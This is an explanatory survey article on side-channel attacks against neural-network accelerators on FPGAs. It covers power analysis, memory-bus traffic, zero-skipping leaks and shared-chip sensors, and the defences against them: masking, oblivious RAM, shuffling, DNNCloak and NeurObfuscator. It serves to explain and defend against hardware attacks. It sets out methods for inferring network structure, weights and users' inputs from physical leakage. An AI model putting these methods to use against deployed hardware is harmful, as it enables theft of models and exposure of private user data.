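# Side-channel attacks on neural networks running on FPGAs, and what masking can prevent

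## What can a neural network on an FPGA give away while it runs?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a very large number of multiplications and additions. These can run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of configurable logic, registers and memory blocks that a designer wires into a custom circuit after manufacture. A circuit built to run neural-network arithmetic quickly is called an accelerator. Like any electronic circuit, an accelerator has physical effects while it works. Its current draw varies, and it fetches data from memory at particular times and addresses. Security researchers call such an effect a side channel when it carries information about the data or the program.

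Since 2018, researchers have used side channels in the laboratory to recover the layout of neural networks on FPGAs, the numbers inside them, and the images users gave them. Designers have responded with defenses such as masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that no single share depends on the secret.

### The arithmetic of a network

Training sets a network's internal numbers before anyone uses it. Running the finished network on new data is inference, and inference is what these attacks target. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe the basic unit, the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function f to the sum:

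y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation function is a simple nonlinear rule. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of the work of inference is multiply-and-accumulate, the repeated step of multiplying and adding the result to a running total.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input, so m inputs and n neurons need m × n weights. A convolution layer, which suits images, needs far fewer. It slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and sums the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, which the next layer takes as its input image.

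The handwriting recognizer that Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020) attacked in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* has a first layer of this type, with 64 kernels of three by three weights (576 weights in all) and an input of 28 by 28 pixels. Each sum depends on only nine pixels, which makes it easier to reconstruct the picture from measurements. This is one reason why *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018), the first power attack on an accelerator's inputs, targeted the first convolution layer.

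Both teams worked with a binarized neural network (BNN), whose weights and activations take only two values, −1 and +1. Each value fits in one bit, and a single logic gate can multiply two of them, so BNNs are common on small FPGAs. The first layer is usually a partial exception, because its inputs are ordinary pixel values from 0 to 255.

### The chip and three styles of accelerator

The smallest working part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores the right output for every combination of its inputs, so it can implement any logic function of those inputs. Next to it are flip-flops, which each hold one bit and update it when the chip's clock ticks. A group of flip-flops holding a number is a register. AMD's design has eight flip-flops for every four lookup tables, according to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar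 and colleagues, 2026). Registers are therefore plentiful, and designers use them freely to split long calculations into short stages. The chip also has ready-made multipliers and block memory, which keeps weights and feature maps close to the arithmetic. Data that does not fit there goes into DRAM, separate memory chips that the FPGA reaches over a bus.

That last boundary matters for security as well as speed because the bus runs outside the chip. Small or heavily compressed networks can avoid it. Forcha and colleagues cite FINN, a 2017 framework for BNNs on FPGAs, where one-bit weights shrank the image classifier AlexNet from 244 megabytes to 7.4, small enough for on-chip memory.

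One popular way to arrange the arithmetic is a systolic array, a grid of identical processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers, in which numbers move to a neighbouring element at every clock tick. Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021) built two small ones for *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*. In the first, a "wavefront" array, every element keeps its own running sum while inputs and weights pass through. In the second, modelled on Google's tensor processing unit, every element keeps one weight and passes the partial sum to its neighbour. In both, some register holds a partial sum that depends on the secret weights, and the array uses the same weight repeatedly.

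A dataflow pipeline, such as FINN's, gives each layer of the network its own hardware. Data stream from one layer's circuit to the next, and the layers can all run at once. This is fast, but it also means that a measurement of the whole chip mixes the activity of several layers.

The sequential BNN engine is at the other extreme, reusing one circuit for every layer in turn. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) built one for *MaskedNet*, the first attempt to protect neural-network hardware against power analysis. Its core is a ten-stage adder tree that sums all the inputs of a neuron in parallel. Registers between the stages store the intermediate sums, so the tree can start on a new neuron before it has finished the earlier ones. With three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, the engine needs about 3,000 clock cycles per image, or roughly one per neuron.

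### Why the power supply carries information

FPGAs consist of CMOS transistors, which draw most of their data-dependent current when they switch between 0 and 1. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this dynamic power:

P = α · C · V² · f

Here C is the capacitance that the circuit has to charge, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency, all more or less fixed for a given design. α is the fraction of the circuit that switches, which depends on the numbers passing through. Two weights that make different bits flip therefore also make the chip draw slightly different amounts of power. Transistors leak some current even when idle, and this static power is no longer negligible on modern chips, but most of the attacks on neural networks rely on switching.

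A trace is a recording of the power draw during a computation. To extract a secret from a trace, an attacker needs to know which part of the circuit to focus on. This is usually the registers because, as Dubey and colleagues explain, they consume significant power compared with the logic between them, "especially in FPGAs". Registers are also easier to predict, because they change from one definite value to another at the clock tick, while the logic between them may flicker several times before it settles.

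The rule of thumb that registers dominate power consumption may not hold for every design. When Wei and colleagues simulated their accelerator, the convolution unit, which does the multiplying and adding, used more than 80 percent of the power, although that figure does not separate the unit's registers from its logic.

The next step is a leakage model, a formula that predicts the measured signal from the values that the circuit is handling. The two most common ones just count bits. The Hamming weight of a binary value is the number of ones in it. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of positions at which they differ. Take an example from Sanjaya and colleagues:

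| | Binary value | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|
| Register before the clock tick | 10110010 | 4 |
| Register after the clock tick | 11011001 | 5 |
| Positions that differ | 01101011 | Hamming distance: 5 |

Five flip-flops change state, so the predicted power is five units. If the register kept the value 11011001 for another cycle, the Hamming weight would still be 5, but the Hamming distance would be 0 and the register would cause almost no switching. Hamming distance is therefore the more natural model for a register. The two models give the same prediction when the register starts from zero, as it does at the beginning of a sum in the arrays of Yoshida and colleagues.

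Brier, Clavier and Olivier proposed the distance model in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004) for devices that run ciphers. They measured distance from an unknown but constant "reference state" and used correlation to check guesses about a secret against real measurements. Both models are crude because they treat all bits as equal and a change from 0 to 1 the same as a change from 1 to 0. Real transistors don't behave quite this way, so later researchers have refined the models. Even the crude versions are good enough for many attacks, because the prediction only has to rise and fall with the power, not match it in watts.

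### Structure, weights and inputs

What could an observer learn? The literature separates three secrets, and it helps to keep them apart because they leak differently.

A network's structure is the number, type and size of its layers, and the kernels and activation functions they use. It affects how long each layer takes and how much data moves, so an observer may be able to infer it without knowing any individual number in the network.

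The weights, which here include the biases, are the numbers that training produced. There can be millions of them, and each has only a small effect on the power draw. But they stay the same from one inference to the next, so an attacker can run the network thousands of times on different inputs and use statistics to separate these small effects from the noise.

The inputs belong to the user and usually change with each run, which makes it harder for an attacker to repeat a measurement. Moini and colleagues had to assume that the victim sends the same image several times. They justify this with the example of surveillance video, where successive frames can be nearly identical.

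An attack that only partly succeeds can also do damage. An approximate copy may be enough for an attacker who wants a working substitute for a network. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that learning just the category of a medical input can reveal a patient's condition.

### Who is watching, and what they already know

Published attacks assume an observer in one of three positions, and what that observer already knows often matters as much as the quality of the measurement.

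The first attacker has physical access to the board, can attach a probe to the power supply and, in most versions of the attack, can feed the accelerator chosen inputs. Dubey and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the network's layout and the hardware design, including its data flow and pipelining, and lacks only the weights and biases. The attacker does not need to see the outputs. Yoshida and colleagues make similar assumptions, but for some networks they assume the attacker also knows the biases. They concede that these conditions favour the attacker, but argue that many products reuse well-known architectures. Encrypting the stored weights does not prevent the attack, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply.

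Wei and colleagues consider a different attacker with access to the board, an insider at the company that designed or hosts the accelerator who wants users' images. The insider knows the network's structure and input size but not its weights. In the stronger version of the attack, the insider can also run chosen images beforehand to learn how power consumption relates to pixels.

Someone watching the memory bus has a narrower view. *Neural ORAM* considers a network owner who lets a customer run the network on the customer's own processor. The customer is curious about the network's structure but does not tamper with anything. They cannot see inside the processor, but they see the network's input and output, the address of every memory access, whether it is a read or a write, and when it happens. Encryption can hide the contents of memory from them but not the pattern of accesses. If the whole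 network fits on the chip, there are no accesses on the bus to watch, which is why Dubey and colleagues rule out memory-pattern attacks on their BNN.

The remaining observer is another user of the same chip. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and researchers have proposed letting several customers share one. The customers' circuits would share no logic or input and output connections, but they would draw current through the same power distribution network, the wiring that supplies the whole chip. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage around it dips and nearby logic slows slightly. Another customer can measure that slowdown with a sensor built from ordinary FPGA logic, without touching the board.

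How much this neighbour knows depends on what the neighbour wants to recover. In *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the attacker wants the network's structure. Moini and colleagues try to recover the input image without knowing the weights. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) also targets the input image and assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture. Knowing how the circuit schedules its work also helps this attack.

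Sources disagree on whether Amazon's cloud service yet allows such a neighbour. The 2023 defence paper describes the F1 service as placing several users on a board. Etim and colleagues say that Amazon gives each FPGA on F1 and its successor F2 to one customer at a time, so the attack is "not yet directly realizable" there. Moini and colleagues recovered images on F1 hardware, but they had the victim's and attacker's circuits on the same chip, which two strangers could not have arranged through Amazon's service. A circuit block bought from an outside supplier may be a more immediate threat, because it could contain a hidden sensor.

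### What is at stake, and how strong the record is

The owner of a network worries mostly about money. Training takes data, expertise and computing power, and a competitor who extracts the trained network gets it without paying for any of them. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") quotes an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. The networks attacked in these FPGA experiments are much smaller, and a typical one recognizes handwritten digits. A stolen network is also easier to fool, because an attacker can study it and craft inputs that it will get wrong. Users worry that their private inputs will leak. A hospital may encrypt a scan all the way to the accelerator, but the accelerator computes on the decrypted image.

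Researchers obtained these results in the laboratory, on equipment they controlled. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) argue that the risk of model theft is "not merely theoretical", citing the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models. But they add that nobody has confirmed this, and they do not connect the case with any side channel.

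Real accelerators are probably harder targets than the ciphers for which these techniques were developed. A cipher has a public algorithm and a key of 128 or 256 bits, while a network may have millions of weights and an unfamiliar design. An accelerator also runs many multiplications at once, so each is a small part of the total signal. Lee and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is hard to reach in many of the attacks on weights and inputs "without very limiting assumptions". Attacks on structure have worked on a wider range of hardware, including some commercial accelerators. Potluri and Koushanfar found that nearly two thirds of the published work on extracting networks from hardware, including both attacks and defences, dealt with processors that do one operation at a time, although most real neural-network products work in parallel.

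## What do memory accesses and their timing reveal about a network's structure?

Most of the attackers described so far already know the network's layout. An attacker who doesn't may be able to infer it from the traffic between an accelerator and its external memory. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018), the founding study in this area, demonstrated this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The attacker feeds inputs to an accelerator and watches its memory accesses, but cannot read the data because the accelerator encrypts it. Hua and colleagues could still narrow a network's structure down to a short list of candidates.

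Masking would not prevent this leak, because it randomizes the values a circuit handles but leaves the addresses and timing of its memory accesses unchanged.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption does not hide the pattern of accesses, because an ordinary memory chip must receive addresses and read or write commands unencrypted. Someone with a probe on the bus can record these requests and count them to find how much data was transferred.

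These records are unusually easy to interpret on a neural-network accelerator. Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators generally follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches, so a network produces much the same pattern on every run. Each layer reads a feature map and some weights, then writes a new feature map, which the next layer reads. When the accelerator reads an address it recently wrote, it has probably started a new layer. Weights are easy to tell apart from feature maps because the accelerator reads weights during inference but never writes them.

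The attacker can therefore measure three blocks of memory for each layer (its input, its weights and its output) as well as the time the layer takes. The timing is coarse because an accelerator's dedicated circuits usually need the same number of clock cycles whatever values they multiply, whereas some microcontrollers take longer to multiply certain numbers. Lee and colleagues conclude that timing mostly reveals totals, such as the number of cycles per layer.

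Encryption is still useful, because without it an attacker may not need a side channel. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on a commercial accelerator in which researchers chilled the host processor's memory, forced an abnormal restart and read the network from that memory.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the accelerator that Hua's team attacked as custom hardware. The same reasoning applies to an FPGA accelerator that keeps its feature maps in external DRAM, but not to a pipeline like FINN's, where feature maps never leave the chip.

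### From block sizes to layer dimensions

Suppose that the input to a convolution layer is W pixels wide and W pixels high, with D channels. (A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue.) The layer has K kernels. Each kernel has F by F weights for every input channel and produces one channel of the output, which is V pixels wide and high. The three blocks then contain this many numbers:

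input = W² × D

weights = F² × D × K

output = V² × K

The output width also depends on the stride S, which is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step, and the padding P, which is the number of extra pixels, usually zeros, that the layer adds along each edge of its input.

V = (W + 2P − F)/S + 1

Many layers then shrink their output by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its largest value or average. The same formula gives the width after pooling, using the pooling window's size and stride. Accelerators often pool before writing to DRAM, in which case someone watching the bus sees only the final size.

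The attacker supplied the image, so they know W and D for the first layer, and each layer's output gives W and D for the next. The remaining unknowns must all be whole numbers, and a sensible designer would not choose a stride or padding larger than the kernel. These limits leave only a few possibilities per layer. Running time rules out some of them, because a layer that does more multiplications takes longer.

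### Why AlexNet has 24 candidates

The first layer of AlexNet takes a colour image 227 pixels wide and applies 96 kernels of 11 by 11, with a stride of 4. Hua and colleagues found two settings that fit the traffic:

| | Padding 1, pooling window 3 | Padding 2, pooling window 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Width after convolution | (227 + 2 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55.5, rounded down to 55 | (227 + 4 − 11)/4 + 1 = 56 |
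| Width after pooling (stride 2) | (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27 | (56 − 4)/2 + 1 = 27 |
| Weights read | 34,848 | 34,848 |
| Values written | 69,984 | 69,984 |

With a padding of 1, the kernel does not fit a whole number of times, so the calculation works only if the accelerator drops the incomplete last step. If it does, the two settings look identical on the bus. Running time does not help much to tell them apart either, since the version with more padding needs less than 4 percent more multiplications.

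The second layer is ambiguous in a different way. It has 256 kernels of 5 by 5, followed by pooling. But a layer with 64 kernels of 10 by 10 and no pooling would also have 614,400 weights and write 43,264 values. It would need only 7 percent fewer multiplications, and Hua and colleagues kept it as a candidate.

Larger differences in running time are more useful. If the second layer used its real kernels with a stride of 2, a padding of 1 and no pooling, it would have the same output size and would read and write the same amount of data. But it would do less than a quarter of the multiplications and should finish much sooner, which is presumably why this option is not on the list.

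The setting chosen for AlexNet's second layer determines the third layer's setting, the fourth layer has only one possible setting, and the fifth has six. That makes 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 candidates for the convolution layers.

An attacker can choose among the candidate structures by training them. Hua and colleagues trained all 24, and the resulting networks labelled between 46.5 and 58.8 percent of images correctly. AlexNet's own structure reached 57.3 percent, and three of the wrong ones did slightly better. Accuracy alone therefore would not identify the original, but an attacker who only wants a working substitute may not need the exact structure.

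Deeper networks do not necessarily have longer lists. Hua and colleagues also studied SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with two ordinary convolution layers and eight "fire modules". Each fire module has a convolution that reduces the number of channels, followed by two convolutions that both read its result. Some of SqueezeNet's connections also skip over a module. The branches and skip connections are visible in the memory traffic because the accelerator reads the same feature map more than once or reads one it wrote several layers earlier.

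SqueezeNet's first layer had nine possible settings, the fire modules had twelve and the last layer had two. Testing every valid combination would have taken a lot of computation, so Hua and colleagues assumed that all eight fire modules are identical. This left one possible setting for the modules and one for the last layer, and therefore nine candidate networks. The assumption is reasonable for networks that repeat a standard building block, as many large CNNs do, but it would fail for a network whose designer tuned each module separately.

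An attacker can choose among the nine candidates without fully training them. Full training of SqueezeNet takes around 70 passes through the data, but the candidates already differed clearly in accuracy after three passes.

### Watching the traffic inside an accelerator

An attacker who can see inside the chip may not need a list. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) studies accelerators that run one layer at a time on a grid of processing elements. It calls these "dataflow" accelerators, a term also used for FINN's pipeline, which runs layers simultaneously.

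They looked at two types of grid, which follow the same principles as the two systolic arrays that Yoshida and colleagues built. In a weight-stationary grid, each element holds a weight, and in an output-stationary grid, each element holds a running sum.

In both types, an on-chip memory called the global buffer sits between the DRAM and the grid. Processing elements pass inputs to their neighbours so the grid doesn't have to fetch them again. The number of new inputs the grid fetches in each clock cycle therefore depends on the kernel's size and stride. The attacker in this study counts the reads and writes at the global buffer in each cycle during the first part of each layer.

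That requires much deeper access than a probe on the memory bus. Weerasena and Mishra suggest a hardware Trojan (a malicious circuit hidden in the chip during design or manufacture), microscopic probes on the chip's wiring, or compromised firmware that reads performance counters. They also assume the attacker knows the size of the grid and how the accelerator distributes work across it.

The additional detail resolves the ambiguity in AlexNet's second layer. On one weight-stationary grid, the total of 614,400 weight reads fit nine combinations of kernel size and number of kernels, including both 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 kernels. But the repeating pattern of input reads showed that each row of the output was 27 values wide before pooling, which the DRAM traffic does not show. Given the stride that the reads implied, a 10 by 10 kernel could produce that width only with a padding of 17.5, which ruled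 it out. Similar checks eliminated all the remaining options except the real one. The attacker needed the cycle-by-cycle counts for only the first 27 of the layer's 11 million cycles.

Weerasena and Mishra worked out the kernel width of AlexNet's first layer on an output-stationary grid by counting the weights the accelerator read before it finished its first output value. They counted 363, which is 11² × 3, so the kernel had to be 11 pixels wide. They also concluded that the layer has no padding, which gives an output width of exactly 55. A padding of 1, as on Hua's list, gives 55 only after rounding down.

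The method produced a single, correct structure for each of the CNNs AlexNet, LeNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, the last of which has 23 convolution layers. Most of the evidence comes from simulating three grid sizes of each accelerator type in STONNE, a cycle-by-cycle simulator. Weerasena and Mishra also built two of the weight-stationary designs on a small Lattice FPGA and again recovered all four structures in every run. They themselves had added the monitoring circuits to the accelerator, to stand in for a Trojan. They tested the output-stationary designs only in simulation.

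Weerasena and Mishra compare the single structure they recover with Hua's 24 candidates for AlexNet and six for LeNet. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hua's attacker never sees inside the chip. The new method also relies on assumptions about typical networks, such as that ReLU is the only activation function on the accelerator and that pooling windows are small and unpadded. A network or accelerator that violates these assumptions could mislead the attacker.

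### When the accelerator skips zeros

The memory traffic described so far depends on the shape of the layers, not on the numbers inside them. A popular optimization makes it depend on those numbers too. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so feature maps contain many zeros, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to the next layer. Many accelerators save time and memory by skipping those multiplications and storing only the nonzero values. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) cite one such technique that at least halves the computation for a ResNet image classifier and cuts it about fivefold for a VGG network.

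The drawback is that the amount of data the accelerator writes now depends on how many sums came out positive. Each sum combines inputs, weights and a bias, so an attacker who chose the inputs can learn something about the weights from the number of values written, while one who already has the weights can learn something about another person's input.

In their 2018 study, Hua and colleagues identified the leak of weights and found that an attacker needs to observe only the memory writes. Wu and colleagues instead tried to infer the label that the network assigns to a user's image. They assumed that the victim runs a publicly known network and that the attacker has a copy of it, including the weights. The attacker runs other images through the copy, counts the nonzero values that each channel of each layer produces, and trains a second, smaller machine-learning model to predict the network's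 label from these counts. The attacker then applies this model to counts from the victim's memory traffic, even if that traffic is encrypted.

| Victim network | Image set | Number of labels | Correct guesses | Correct guesses with blurred counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77% | 51% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 40% | 32% |
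| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,000 | 24% | 20% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time with ten labels and 0.1 percent of the time with a thousand. For AlexNet, the correct label was among the attacker's top five guesses 47 percent of the time. The last column shows the results when the attacker could count only groups of 8 values (16 for ResNet-18), as might happen when a cache fetches several values together. The guesses were worse but still far better than chance. Wu and colleagues also tried a different form of skipping, in which the network drops whole channels that it treats as unimportant for a particular image. The attacker still guessed 62 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly.

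All of these experiments were simulations, and Wu and colleagues leave to future research whether the attack works on real systems. If it does, it would be more troubling for users than the attacks on structure, because it reveals something new with every image, while a network's structure is a single secret belonging to its owner.

Skipping zeros can affect running time as well as memory traffic. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used the time saved on multiplications to predict a network's classifications. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2026) found a related leak in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in some Intel processors. The time AMX takes depends on the values it multiplies and can reveal which weights are zero. An FPGA design that speeds up multiplication by zero could have the same problem.

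### Networks with missing weights

Some networks also have many zeros among their weights, because developers often remove, or prune, weights that make little difference. Accelerators for these sparse networks compress both weights and feature maps. The compression interferes with the method of Hua and colleagues, because the size of a compressed block depends on how many nonzero values it contains and no longer gives the dimensions of the layer.

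In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) could find the sizes of the accelerator's processing loops for the first layer of an ordinary, dense VGG-16 just by analysing how often its memory accesses repeated. For sparse networks, they describe HuffDuff, an attack that Dingqing Yang and colleagues developed specifically for accelerators that compress their data.

HuffDuff infers the width of a network's kernel from how pixels near the edge of an image affect the output. The attacker submits a series of images that are blank except for one pixel, which moves each time. A pixel at the edge affects fewer outputs than one in the middle, because part of the kernel's path would lie outside the image. In a single row of pixels, with a kernel five wide and no missing weights, the outermost pixel can affect three outputs, the next one four, and every pixel further in five. The number of nonzero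 outputs, which compression makes visible in the memory traffic, therefore changes as the pixel moves inwards and levels off at a point that depends on the kernel's width.

The attack mainly reveals the size of the kernels in each layer. Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the edge effect with kernels of several sizes and levels of sparsity, and then with a scaled version of LeNet. They counted nonzero values in calculated feature maps rather than measuring an FPGA. The effect was strongest in LeNet's first layer and weaker in later ones, although these still leaked some information. Encrypting the weights made no difference because the number of nonzero outputs stayed the same.

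### Sharing memory with another user

The attacks on memory traffic described so far need some way to see addresses, such as a probe on the memory bus or a view inside the chip. A cloud customer who rents part of an FPGA may have no such access, but could share the board's DRAM with the victim. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA*, a 2022 survey, names the DRAM, the power distribution network and PCIe (the link between the FPGA board and its host computer) as resources that users of the same FPGA share.

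When two users compete for the same memory, each can slow the other down. DRAM consists of banks, and each bank has a row buffer that holds one row of data at a time. The bank responds quickly to a request for the row in the buffer, but must close that row before opening another. An attacker can open a row, wait, and then time another access to it. A slow response suggests that somebody else has used the bank in the meantime. Security researchers call this general approach Prime+Probe, and first used it on processor caches.

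In *Trusted Memory Access Monitoring (TMAM)*, Chadalavada, Tambe and colleagues describe attacks of this type on DDR4, a widespread generation of DRAM. The attacks work between users whose circuits occupy isolated regions of the same FPGA. They propose a monitor that watches for suspicious bursts of memory accesses. It sits in the shell, the part of the FPGA's configuration that the cloud provider controls.

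It is less clear how much this channel would reveal about a neural network. An attacker with a probe on the bus can read every address, but a neighbouring user can only measure delays in the memory banks that both users share. The neighbour might still detect when a large layer starts and ends, and so how long it takes, but would find it much harder to obtain the exact block sizes in Hua's equations. Like the power attacks from a neighbouring circuit, this attack requires a cloud company to put two customers on one chip.

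Memory activity may leak in other ways on chips that combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor. Quéré, Méndez Real and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Exploitation of DRAM Access Patterns for Fingerprinting FPGA-CPU Environments*, consider an attacker who controls the FPGA part and wants to know what the processor is doing. When the processor needs data that is not in its cache, it fetches it from DRAM, which slightly changes the power draw. Other researchers had already detected these changes with an electromagnetic probe. Quéré and colleagues wanted to find out whether a sensor made of FPGA logic could do the same, and had started experiments on a small development board but had no results yet.

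Power measurements will probably be less useful in the cloud, where large power supplies serve both processors and FPGAs and add a lot of noise. Delays on the PCIe link may reveal more there. According to Quéré and colleagues, researchers have measured PCIe bandwidth from a circuit on a cloud FPGA and trained a machine-learning model to recognize which accelerator another customer was running. This tells the attacker what kind of circuit the other customer has, which is much less information than the dimensions of each layer.

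## Can memory traffic be hidden, and at what cost?

Encryption hides the data on the memory bus but not the pattern of accesses, and even this partial protection can slow the system down. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) cites a finding that encrypting everything cuts performance by more than half.

The access pattern can also expose users' inputs. In *Privado* (2018), an attacker watched a neural network run inside an enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor's memory. The attacker predicted encrypted inputs from the access pattern alone, with 97 percent accuracy for handwritten digits and 71 percent for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

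A designer can hide the whole memory access pattern or only the parts that attackers use. Che and Wang list four such parts: reads of recently written addresses, the amount of memory each layer touches, the rate of accesses, and the jump to a new block of weight addresses when a layer begins. Hua and colleagues relied on the first two. In Che and Wang's tests, convolution layers averaged 95 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers only 32.

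### Oblivious RAM

The most thorough defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), a cryptographic technique that makes the sequence of memory accesses independent of the program and its data. It repeatedly moves data to new addresses and mixes redundant accesses with the real ones. An observer can't tell whether two accesses involve the same data, and so can't detect when a layer reads the previous layer's output.

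ORAM has a mathematical proof of security covering the whole access pattern, which none of the lower-overhead defences can offer. But the usual guarantee is only that an attacker can't distinguish between programs that make the same number of accesses. The attacker can still learn the total number, and therefore roughly how long the network runs.

Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava (2019), in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, consider ORAM impractical here because even the best schemes make at least log N accesses, on average, for each one the program needs, where N is the number of addresses. For a million addresses, log₂ N is about 20, so a million useful accesses would become about 20 million. This slows neural networks badly because memory traffic usually limits their speed.

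Papers on neural networks often put the overhead of oblivious RAM (ORAM) at about ten times. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, cite up to ten times the memory bandwidth, and Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, cite about ten times the latency (the time a network takes to produce its output). Both teams took their figures from earlier work on ORAM and did not measure the overhead for a neural network.

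### Shuffled addresses and dummy accesses

Liu and colleagues replaced ORAM with an oblivious shuffle. In its simplest form, the processor reads a block of memory in address order, rearranges the data privately on the chip, and writes it back in address order with fresh encryption. An observer sees the same accesses regardless of the new arrangement. The program can then use each item at its new address without further overhead, so accessing each of N items once takes a constant multiple of N accesses instead of N log N.

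To reduce overhead further, Liu and colleagues shuffle only the addresses in use around each layer boundary. The attacker can see that a shuffle has happened, but not exactly when one layer ended and the next began. Each possible boundary gives different block sizes, so the attacker has to solve Hua's equations for all of them. Liu and colleagues also randomize the overall memory layout and add dummy accesses.

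The defence was tested on simulated memory traffic from four CNNs with four to eight layers, against a version of Hua's attack adapted to it. Without protection, the attack left one to eight candidate structures per network. The defence made the attacker's work grow exponentially, while its memory overhead stayed low and did not increase with the network's depth.

Che and Wang later objected that a layer still has to read what the previous one wrote, wherever the data are stored, and that the table recording a full shuffle would be too big for the chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, point out that the next layer reads the real outputs but not the dummy ones. In a scaled-down first layer of VGG-16, this difference was enough to separate 784 dummy writes from 1,568 real ones.

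Random extra traffic does little against attackers who use machine learning. Hu and colleagues trained a model, borrowed from speech recognition, to infer a network's sequence of layers from memory traffic and timing on an Nvidia GPU. They measured its error rate as the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the inferred sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The error rate was 0.08 with 5 percent random noise in the traffic volumes, and still only 0.16 with 30 percent. The model also uses the typical order of layers, so it can often identify a layer correctly from its neighbours even when the measurement is poor.

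DNNCloak aims its changes at the four clues instead. It has four main parts:

- An address randomizer scatters data across memory. Che and Wang use a lightweight scrambling circuit that needs 6 bytes of on-chip storage and adds less than three clock cycles.
- The "Layer Divider" splits a convolution layer into a random number of sub-layers. Each sub-layer also reads the previous one's output, although it doesn't need it, so the observer sees layer boundaries that aren't there.
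- The "Layer Shrinker" keeps a random portion of each feature map on the chip, which falsifies the block sizes on the bus.
- The "Layer Obfuscator" adds dummy accesses to pooling layers until they are as busy as convolution layers.

Che and Wang designed this defence mainly against Hua's attack, and report that it can reduce memory cycles to 86 percent of those of an unprotected network. Data that stay on the chip don't have to cross the bus, which can save more time than the dummy accesses add. Some of the speed therefore comes from keeping data on the chip, which an unprotected accelerator could do too.

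### Disguising the network

Another option is to leave the hardware alone and run a different network that computes the same function. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, built a software tool that does this. One of its tricks is to split a convolution layer into two smaller ones and join their outputs. Another is to copy some of a layer's channels and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The tool can also insert a layer that does nothing. If I is a layer that passes on its input unchanged, then for any weights W and input x

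ReLU(I · ReLU(W · x)) = ReLU(W · x)

because ReLU has no further effect on numbers that are already positive or zero. A search procedure modelled on evolution looks for the combination of changes that most confuses an attacker within a latency budget set by the user.

Li and colleagues tested the tool on GPUs against an attack like Hu's. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the attacker's answer was wrong by 44 layers, an error rate of 2.44, while latency rose by 2 percent. In another test, the attacker mistook a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels for one with 207 and 93. Li and colleagues believe the tool would also work on FPGAs but did not test it there.

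Che and Wang consider this approach basically flawed because the disguised network works just as well as the original, so a thief can steal the disguised one instead. Experiments by Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disguised network may be harder to use than this implies. A thief who has only the structure must train it, and when the researchers trained disguised versions of VGG-11, accuracy stayed near 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten labels, while the original structure reached about 70 percent.

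But Ahmadi and colleagues also found a way to remove the disguise. They generated 2,000 random networks, ran them through NeurObfuscator, and trained a model of the kind used for language translation to recover the original layer sequences from the disguised ones. The model reduced the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 networks not used in training, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four well-known networks, including VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The disguise also added more latency than in Li's tests, an average of 37 percent.

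The attack worked because Ahmadi and colleagues had NeurObfuscator, which is public, and because the tool tends to make similar changes to similar networks. Cryptographers try to avoid this weakness by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. NeurObfuscator has no key, so its protection depends on the attacker not knowing what changes it tends to make, and anyone with a copy can learn them by generating examples.

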